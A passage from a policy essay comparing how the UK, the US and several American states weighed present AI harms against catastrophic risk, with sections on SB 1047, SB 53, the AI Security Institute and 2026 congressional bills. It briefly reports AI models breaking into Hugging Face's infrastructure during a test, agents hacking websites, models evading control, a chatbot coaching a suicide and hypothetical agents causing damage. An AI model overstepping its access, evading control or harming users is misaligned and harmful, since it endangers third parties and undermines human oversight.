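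They thought Rishi Sunak's government had swung too far towards "high-stakes AI safety" during 2023. Ministers had disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council, whose job included promoting the growth of AI. The taskforce on the most capable models had become the UK's AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

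Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said its work was still balanced. The committee found some programmes that supported her claim, including a £400,000 competition to make AI fairer. The institute's budget was a thousand times the competition's, but it covered several years, and the competition was only one of the government's programmes.

The committee mostly wanted more help for the AI industry, including computing power, skills and support for companies that grow out of university research. It also wanted faster work on nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images, disinformation and discrimination. The proposed "rebalance" therefore covered both present harms and economic opportunity, with more emphasis on economic opportunity.

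The committee also treated catastrophic risk differently from existential risk. It defined a catastrophe as about 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in damage, which it thought unlikely within three years but possible. Members worried that one would come without warning. McLean confirmed that scientists had well-understood warning signs for a pandemic but no agreed ones for an AI catastrophe. The committee asked the institute to develop such signs as "an immediate priority". It also called for compulsory safety tests on the riskiest models, because it thought relying on a few companies' promises would be "naïve".

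The same people who called existential risk a distraction were therefore asking for more work on catastrophic risk than the government had planned.

The three years covered by the committee's forecast are almost over, and its prediction about existential risk has held so far. Its assessment of what models could do has held up less well. It cited research suggesting that AI agents could not yet carry out sophisticated hacking semi-autonomously, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A three-year forecast is also a poor guide to when work should start, since good tests might take longer than that to develop. The committee pointed out that the seat belt was invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983.

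The government first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), sent a friendlier formal reply in April. Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, answered that the two sides had more in common than the media comment suggested. She welcomed the government's work on safety tests and its research and commercial programmes, but noted that it had conceived many of those programmes before the swing towards safety.

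In May, Donelan called the government's approach balanced and defended the AI Safety Institute, which had just agreed to work with its American counterpart. She announced no cut to safety work, and the committee had not asked for one.

Labour won the general election that July and went further in the direction the committee had criticised. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the science minister, Patrick Vallance, promising the Lords in November that a new law would bind the few companies with the most advanced models and give the institute a legal basis. He said the law would focus on systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", and that existing regulators would deal with AI in particular sectors. But he defended voluntary safety testing in the same speech.

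In that debate, Stowell again asked for warning signs of biological attacks and for tests limited to the largest and riskiest models. Another peer, Jim Knight, agreed with the committee that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but, according to Hansard, thought it still needed "a regulatory response".

Ministers then delayed Vallance's law by at least a year, the Guardian reported in June 2025, to write a broader bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. This looks more like displacement than anything the committee did, since a narrow measure on frontier models had to wait while ministers dealt with a grievance that writers and musicians already had. But ministers had also reportedly wanted to align with the Trump administration, and they had postponed the measure, not rejected it.

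### What California's bill would have done

California is the best candidate for a case where present harms displaced catastrophic-risk policy. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, which targeted catastrophic risk. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of such models.

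The computing threshold was ten times the EU's. A model with a trillion parameters would have crossed it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
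- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person
- anything else of comparable gravity

A company would not have been responsible for a model repeating information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

Before training began, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety plan with a testing procedure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to California's attorney general, who could have sued. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to ask whether a customer meant to train a model of this size.

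Critics concerned about present harms noticed that this regulation was almost entirely model-based and that none of it depended on whether anyone used the model for hiring, lending or policing.

### The argument from present harms

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. A group of Californian members of Congress later urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, partly because they said it paid too little attention to deepfakes and disinformation, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported.

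Lofgren also objected that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law. She feared that developers would stop sharing their models if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the shutdown rule applied only to models still in the developer's possession, which the text of the bill confirms. He also said, correctly, that the harms in his bill were catastrophic but "not necessarily existential". A cyberattack that does $500 million in damage would not threaten humanity's survival, and Lofgren had made the bill sound more speculative than it was.

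His main answer was that California's legislators consider bills one at a time, so no single bill has to cover everything. He listed nine bills on present harms, including ones on sexual deepfakes, election advertisements and biased decision-making software, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting these.

*SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a letter from opponents of the bill published by the trade association NetChoice, called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". But NetChoice also opposed a Californian bill to limit "addictive feeds" on children's phones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). It is fair to ask a trade group that objects to a law on theoretical harms which laws on actual harms it supports.

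### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The European Commission had reasoned similarly in 2021.

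By that criterion, a small program that screens job applications needs strict rules more than a huge general model that people use to write poems, because hiring is a critical decision.

This is a weak criticism of a law against bioweapons, because a model sold for writing poems may also be able to help a terrorist. SB 1047 would have made the developer test whether the model could help cause mass casualties, without regulating the poems.

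Newsom's better objection was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The bill partly addressed this by letting a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027. But the $100 million condition would have stayed, so the law still would not have covered a cheap model built to design viruses. His objection supported a broader law, and it came from concern about catastrophe rather than present harms.

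Lofgren cited present harms against SB 1047 openly, while Newsom did so by implication. He never wrote that present harms mattered more, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he contrasted the bill with the more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous month. Twelve days before the veto, he told a San Francisco conference that he was weighing which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other bills on his desk "more surgical".

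### The bills he signed

On the day of the veto, the California governor's office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which listed the AI bills Newsom had signed over 30 days. It gave the total as 17 but listed 18. Several would have pleased Harris. One made it a crime to distribute a realistic sexual deepfake that causes its subject serious distress. Another required health insurers that use AI to judge whether care is necessary to look at each patient's own medical history, and barred the software from replacing health professionals' decisions. Others dealt with labels on AI-generated content, child sexual abuse images and fake election material.

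Harris had unintentionally helped inspire the election bills. After Elon Musk shared a doctored video that imitated her voice, Newsom promised to make such manipulation illegal.

Newsom could have signed the catastrophic-risk bill, SB 1047, along with the other 18, so he did not have to choose between catastrophic risk and present harms. The legislature had passed the bills separately, and rejecting SB 1047 freed no money or staff to fight deepfakes. Some of the 18 had little to do with harm, such as one that added AI to the school curriculum.

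On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a bill ordering the state's emergency office to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through events with mass casualties. An assessment is much weaker than a duty on developers, but it suggests he was still concerned about such events.

Lofgren also did not get everything she wanted on present harms. Her list included discrimination, and Wiener had pointed her to a bill that would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' effects. That bill failed in the legislature at the end of August, so applicants rejected by biased software in California gained nothing from the defeat of SB 1047.

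### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom gave another reason at the San Francisco conference: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi warned that the bill could stifle innovation, and Meta, OpenAI and other companies pressed Newsom to reject it.

Another of Newsom's vetoes that weekend supports this explanation. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he rejected a bill backed by the Teamsters union that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, as he had rejected a similar one in 2023. The bill would have protected truck drivers' jobs, a nearer concern than catastrophe. Worry about driving away the technology industry explains that veto better than a preference for addressing nearer concerns does.

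Uncertainty may also have mattered. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't predict the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer. Newsom had joked that the decision on a bill like this depended on how persuasive the last caller was.

The best evidence is SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had asked a group of academics to study how to regulate frontier models, and they published their report in June 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) described SB 53 as building on their recommendations. The Hill called it the successor to SB 1047, which had been "much stricter".

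Like SB 1047, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and applies wherever people deploy them. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, which suggests that he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 mainly because of how much it demanded of developers, rather than because it ignored deployment. He may also have changed his mind about deployment after reading the report, but in that case he did not hold the objection very firmly.

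Wiener's complaint about the veto suggests the same thing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom had badly wanted the law to depend on deployment, he could have asked for an amendment.

SB 1047 therefore meets all three conditions if Newsom's hints and Lofgren's letter count as officials citing present harms. But Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without the argument from present harms, because he also worried about California's dominance. The veto delayed catastrophic-risk policy by a year, and the bill's toughest duties were lost.

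### Britain drops bias

Officials can also do the reverse and drop work on present harms because they think catastrophic risk is more serious. The clearest example is in Britain.

When the UK's AI Safety Institute was new, a government official told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the institute would examine "societal harms" and consult professional ethicists. The committee asked the institute to go further by taking on ethicists and social scientists as advisers and developing reliable ways to find and reduce harms such as discrimination.

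On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

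Bias was within the institute's remit until the government removed it, giving more serious dangers as the reason. No other case, in either direction, fits the conditions as well. In the other cases, ministers left people to infer that one danger had displaced another, whereas this announcement mentioned both in the same sentence.

But Kyle kept some present harms on the agenda. Criminals already use AI for fraud and to make sexual images of children, and the institute would now do more about both. Politicians can also take up these causes more easily, since MPs in Teneo's survey thought fraud a far more persuasive argument against AI than bias.

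Kyle may have had a diplomatic motive too. The Trump administration regarded much work on AI bias as left-wing politics, and three days earlier Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation of technology at a summit in Paris. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop the word "bias", regardless of its views on bioweapons. No minister gave this reason, so it is a guess based on the timing.

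Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. If so, the name change ended little research on bias, presumably because the institute had not been doing much of it.

### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced in London, changed similarly on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said the center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

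Ten months earlier, Lofgren had used the same adjective, "demonstrable," for discrimination and deepfakes, to distinguish them from mass-casualty weapons. Evidence that AI is useful to weapon-makers had grown since then, but not enough to explain the reversal. Speakers seem to have come to use "demonstrable" for whichever risks they already take seriously.

Harris had wanted the institute to write guidance on reducing algorithmic discrimination, but the center's new tasks did not include this. The result resembles Britain's, but the reasons were different. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He did not argue that staff had to stop working on discrimination because bioweapons were more urgent. The administration would probably have ended that work even without any concern about engineered pandemics.

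In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which made the same distinction in more detail. It recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. It also recommended testing frontier models for dangers to national security and requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

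Unlike discrimination, sexual deepfakes remained a policy concern. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May, and the plan proposed further measures to help courts deal with forged evidence. In both countries, then, officials continued to address present harms that they could treat as crimes. They dropped discrimination by employers and benefits offices, although Robert Williams's wrongful arrest was as real an injury as any fraud.

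### When both lost to growth

Other decisions weakened catastrophic-risk policy without helping the victims of present harms. Within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had dealt with both kinds of danger. The Republican platform had promised to revoke it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days later Trump signed a new order with the stated aim of sustaining American "dominance" in AI.

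Biden's order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety-test results, until Trump revoked it. Nobody in the Trump administration defended this change by saying that officials should spend the time on present harms such as wrongful arrests.

Unlike the reporting rule for frontier models, the rules on the government's own use of AI partly survived. Harris had announced a draft in London, and the Biden administration later put the rules into force. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced them, but kept requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals when agencies use AI for important decisions. Someone who lost a disability benefit because of an algorithm therefore still had some protection.

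Whether the Trump administration kept a rule is better explained by the burden it placed on industry than by the kind of risk it addressed. The surviving rules bound federal agencies, so they placed little burden on AI companies, whereas the reporting rule had applied to the companies themselves. The survival of those rules therefore doesn't show that the administration put present harms first.

Vance set out the same priorities on 11 February at the Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected that established companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and Alvaro Bedoya later voiced a similar suspicion. When Vance mentioned bias, he meant political bias in what AI systems tell people.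 He didn't cite discrimination in hiring, lending or policing as a reason to worry less about catastrophe.

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the declaration did not deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance.

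The French hosts were more responsible than Vance for displacing catastrophic risk. They had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its subject to include jobs, culture and the public interest. Catastrophic risk, the main topic at Bletchley, became one of many in Paris. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

Some of that lost time went to subjects that matter to people whom AI is affecting now, but investment gained more. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion for AI in France, and no discussion of bias or lost jobs produced anything on that scale. Because the summits had never imposed binding rules, the Paris summit changed governments' discussions more than companies' obligations.

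Competitiveness could hurt rules on present harms just as easily, as it did when the EU delayed its duties for hiring software.

| Case | What was at stake | Reasons officials gave | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords report, February 2024 | The UK government's emphasis on AI safety | Nearer risks and economic opportunity | No cut to safety work; the committee itself asked for compulsory tests | No displacement |
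| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Compulsory tests, audits and shutdown plans for the largest models | Present harms (Lofgren); deployment and innovation (Newsom) | Vetoed; a lighter law followed a year later | Partial displacement; innovation probably mattered more |
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Federal policy on both kinds of danger | Innovation and opposition to left-wing ideas | Reporting by developers ended; some rules for agencies survived | Both lost to growth |
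| Paris summit, February 2025 | International talks on catastrophic risk | Opportunity (Vance); a wider agenda (France) | Catastrophic risk became one topic among many | Mostly lost to growth; slight displacement |
| UK institute, February 2025 | Research on bias | More serious threats to security | Bias dropped; fraud and child abuse kept | Displacement in reverse, for bias only |
| US institute and AI Action Plan, June and July 2025 | Guidance on discrimination and misinformation | Innovation and opposition to censorship | Dropped; tests for weapons and cyberattacks kept | Same result as in Britain, but for other reasons |

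## When did governments address both together?

Governments have combined work on present harms and catastrophic risk in three ways. Some have addressed both in one document, with separate parts for different officials to carry out. Others have passed separate laws at about the same time. Legislators have also proposed using one tool, such as mandatory incident reports, for both. That could save money, but it works only if legislators define the tool broadly enough to cover both.

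### One document with separate parts

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is the clearest example of a document that addressed present harms and catastrophic risk in separate parts. For catastrophic risk, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president make demands on companies for national defence. Any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because even a much smaller one might help somebody design a virus.

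The section on civil rights required the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to hire people. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for algorithms in state and local benefits programmes, including ways for people to appeal decisions to a human. The attorney general had to report on AI in policing, sentencing and parole.

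This arrangement largely avoided the problem of limited staff. An employment lawyer at the Labor Department would not have been reading reports about training runs anyway, so the work on bioweapons took little of her time. The two parts still shared the White House's attention, but the order set deadlines for each, which made either one harder to forget.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed on 1 November 2023, also covers both dangers but does much less about present harms. It lists fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias among the matters governments need to address, and it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. But its agenda for cooperation is about frontier models. The signatories agreed to study the risks of those models together and develop policies to deal with them. They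 made no commitment to act on present harms such as biased hiring software.

The EU's AI Act is closer to Biden's order in this respect, because it has officials to enforce each of its two sets of rules, one for uses of AI and one for models.

### California's two laws

In autumn 2025, California addressed catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms in separate laws. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 53 on 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and signed SB 243 two weeks later.

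The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk but sets a lower threshold for it than most researchers use. To count as catastrophic, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision.

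The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals with companion chatbots, programs that can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The bill applies to these chatbots regardless of how much computing power went into them.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with stricter duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to Californians |
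| Main duties | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model | Have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service |
| Extra protection | Employees who work on these risks may report serious dangers without retaliation | Children get a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and protection from sexual content |
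| Reports to the state | Serious incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use of models, normally every three months | Number of referrals to crisis services, every year from July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, or an employee who suffers retaliation | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above the threshold and uses it to run an app in which teenagers talk to invented characters. SB 53 requires the company to publish how it assesses whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and SB 243 requires it to have a procedure for responding when a 15-year-old tells a character that she wants to die. Only SB 243 would apply to a ten-person start-up that built a similar app on the same model.

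SB 53 also requires companies to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, a danger the EU's rules may miss. But an analysis for the California State Assembly called the law "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can be fined.

Passing separate laws meant that neither campaign had to win over the other's opponents. A California Legislature analysis lists the sponsors of SB 53 as Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic justice, and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to another of the Legislature's analyses, Californian paediatricians and Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, supported SB 243, while a coalition led by the trade association TechNet opposed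 it. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits of companion chatbots, but the final law does not.

The two laws, one on bioweapons and one on suicidal teenagers, address both catastrophic risk and present harm. Neither deals with hiring, benefits or policing, so they don't help a man who spends a night in a cell because of a false facial-recognition match.

New York also addressed both within two months. Its law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and, like California's, requires a procedure for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers frontier models.

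### One tool for both risks

A government might be able to use the same systems for present harms and catastrophic risk. An office that collects reports of AI accidents could investigate both a stolen model and a chatbot that told a child how to hang himself. An auditor already inside a company could check both its protection against model theft and its record on bias. Whistleblower laws could protect employees who report either kind of problem.

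Three American states have passed laws with some of these tools. Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois law gives developers until 2028 to meet some of its duties.

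| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

However, these tools barely address present harms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk as California does, and they apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws address bias, discrimination or consumer deception, but the RAISE Act does not.

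The facial-recognition software that led to Robert Williams's arrest in 2020 was far too small to count as a frontier model under the laws. Even if a frontier model had made the same mistake, its developer would not have had to report it, because the list of serious incidents doesn't include false arrests, wrongly refused disability benefits or sexual deepfakes. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify either, unless a court decided that the developer had lost control of the model, a phrase the laws don't define. Sixty such suicides would probably not count as a catastrophe, because the deaths must result from a single incident and each suicide would follow a separate series of conversations.

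The laws do cover some harm to individuals. Developers must report a loss of control or the theft of a model if it kills or injures even one person. From January 2027, if a frontier model directing warehouse robots ignored an order to stop and broke a worker's arm, its developer would have 72 hours to report it to New York. Legislators presumably included such cases because a small loss of control may be a warning of a larger one, but the report would also record the worker's injury.

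The laws might not require developers to report some warnings of catastrophe. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the break-in began in an internal test. California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless they designed the test to bring out that behaviour. It is therefore doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

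The audits and whistleblower rules are just as narrow. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk, including its own published plan, so they will have no reason to look for biased answers. California and Illinois give special protection to employees responsible for dealing with serious incidents. An employee who finds that a chatbot discriminates against Black customers must rely on older whistleblower laws, which often help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and discrimination is usually illegal. Building a dangerous model may be legal, so employees worried about catastrophe had more need of a new law.

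The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill by Illinois state representative Daniel Didech, would have used the same tools more broadly. It would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers each to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". The attorney general would have received reports about incidents with frontier models and with chatbots, and the bill would also have protected whistleblowers. SB 315 places no duties on chatbot providers that don't develop frontier models.

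Broader reporting has a cost. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a year about chatbots that upset or misled somebody, and five about models that escaped control. Its staff can investigate 1,000. If they choose at random, they will investigate each report with a probability of 0.1, so the chance that they miss all five escapes is roughly

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

They could solve this by putting reports of escapes in a separate queue with its own staff. But the office would then run two systems and save little besides rent.

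### The warnings of September 2026

Many members of Congress turned to catastrophic risk in September 2026, after warnings from people who had worked on frontier models. Jacob Coxon posted his warning on X on 8 September. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had just left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares in the company. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% in the next decade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

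Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" a person could use. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would propose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan special committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

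Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. They argued that swarms of AI agents that had hacked websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Because the hacking had already happened, their argument depended less on forecasts.

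Other members stayed sceptical. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but also wanted regulation to start with the industry.

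None of these sceptics argued that Congress should spend the time on wrongful arrests or deepfakes instead. Johnson's reason was competition, and the anonymous Democrat didn't believe the forecast. Zoe Lofgren, by contrast, had cited present harms as a reason to oppose SB 1047 two years earlier.

There is also little sign that the warnings drew attention away from present harms. Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the 11 dealt with frontier models, so legislation on catastrophic risk was waiting too. Senators didn't expect the new proposals to advance either, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House had only a few working days left before a six-week recess for the elections.

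California continued to legislate on present harms. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, Newsom signed a group of child-safety laws that limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). At an event that day, Maria Raine held a photograph of her son Adam, who had killed himself after a chatbot "coached" him (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). Legislators had written the laws before the extinction warnings, so the laws are weak evidence of what those warnings did, but Newsom signed them while the warnings were prominent in the news.

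The anonymous Democrat's other comment is better evidence that attention is limited. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because "it would be a waste" for the staff of other committees to spend time learning the subject in depth. Such a committee could hear from both benefit claimants and biologists, but it would have to divide its hearings between them. House Democrats had not decided whether to create it, but many said they would address AI in 2027 if they won the elections.

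### Consumer groups and AI safety groups write to the Senate

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September. The organisations included AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and consumer groups, such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They wrote that advanced AI posed substantial catastrophic risks and plausibly existential ones. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, and independent experts to run compulsory tests. They also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws.

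Some of the signatories had earlier campaigned about present harms. Common Sense Media had supported California's law on companion chatbots. The Tech Oversight Project had organised the letter thanking Harris for her London speech, in which she asked for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2026 it signed a letter mainly about the most extreme part of that spectrum. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed.

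This coalition would have been hard to imagine during the quarrel of 2023. The consumer and child-safety groups joined it, but DAIR and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League did not sign. The letter does not mention wrongful arrests, biased hiring or lost benefits.

Present harms had a smaller role in the letter. The signatories cited products that endanger their users as a reason not to trust AI companies. Near the end, they said that further requirements for child chatbot safety also deserve Congress's attention, but they did not list them among the things they considered essential.

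These groups worried most about the negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of those talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. A consumer group could oppose self-policing without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

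### The bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. The government's power to issue emergency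 orders stopping dangerous work would begin almost immediately, but most of the rules would start 18 months later.

Jacobs wrote to Harris in 2023 to urge her to keep promoting civil rights. Her later sponsorship of limits on self-improving AI is evidence that a politician can take up catastrophic risk after working on present harms, but we can't tell from it whether she now spends less time on civil rights.

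All three bills are mainly about frontier models, and the regulator would still have to judge a model dangerous before anyone could block it. The part most likely to help an ordinary victim is the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, which would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a cheap hotel, and it breaks into a small guest house's booking system and deletes the reservations. The owner could claim compensation from the developer, even for a few thousand dollars of damage to one person.

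The rule would leave out many present harms. When a man uses AI to make fake pornography of his former girlfriend, the program does what he intended. A teenager who kills himself after talking to a chatbot is a user, so he might not count as a third party. If an employer buys software that ranks women lower, a court would have to decide whether the ranking was an unintended action by the model or the employer's decision.

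No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability is also a much weaker protection against one, and the SAFE AI Act's tests before release matter more in that case.

The Trump administration had adopted a version of one of these tools. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That was less than four months after the president had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

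### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Two academic articles had argued for this kind of cooperation before most of these laws existed. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas wrote about researchers worried about the near term and those worried about the long term. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Two judges, for example, may both want to free a prisoner, one because of his rights and the other because prison would do no good.

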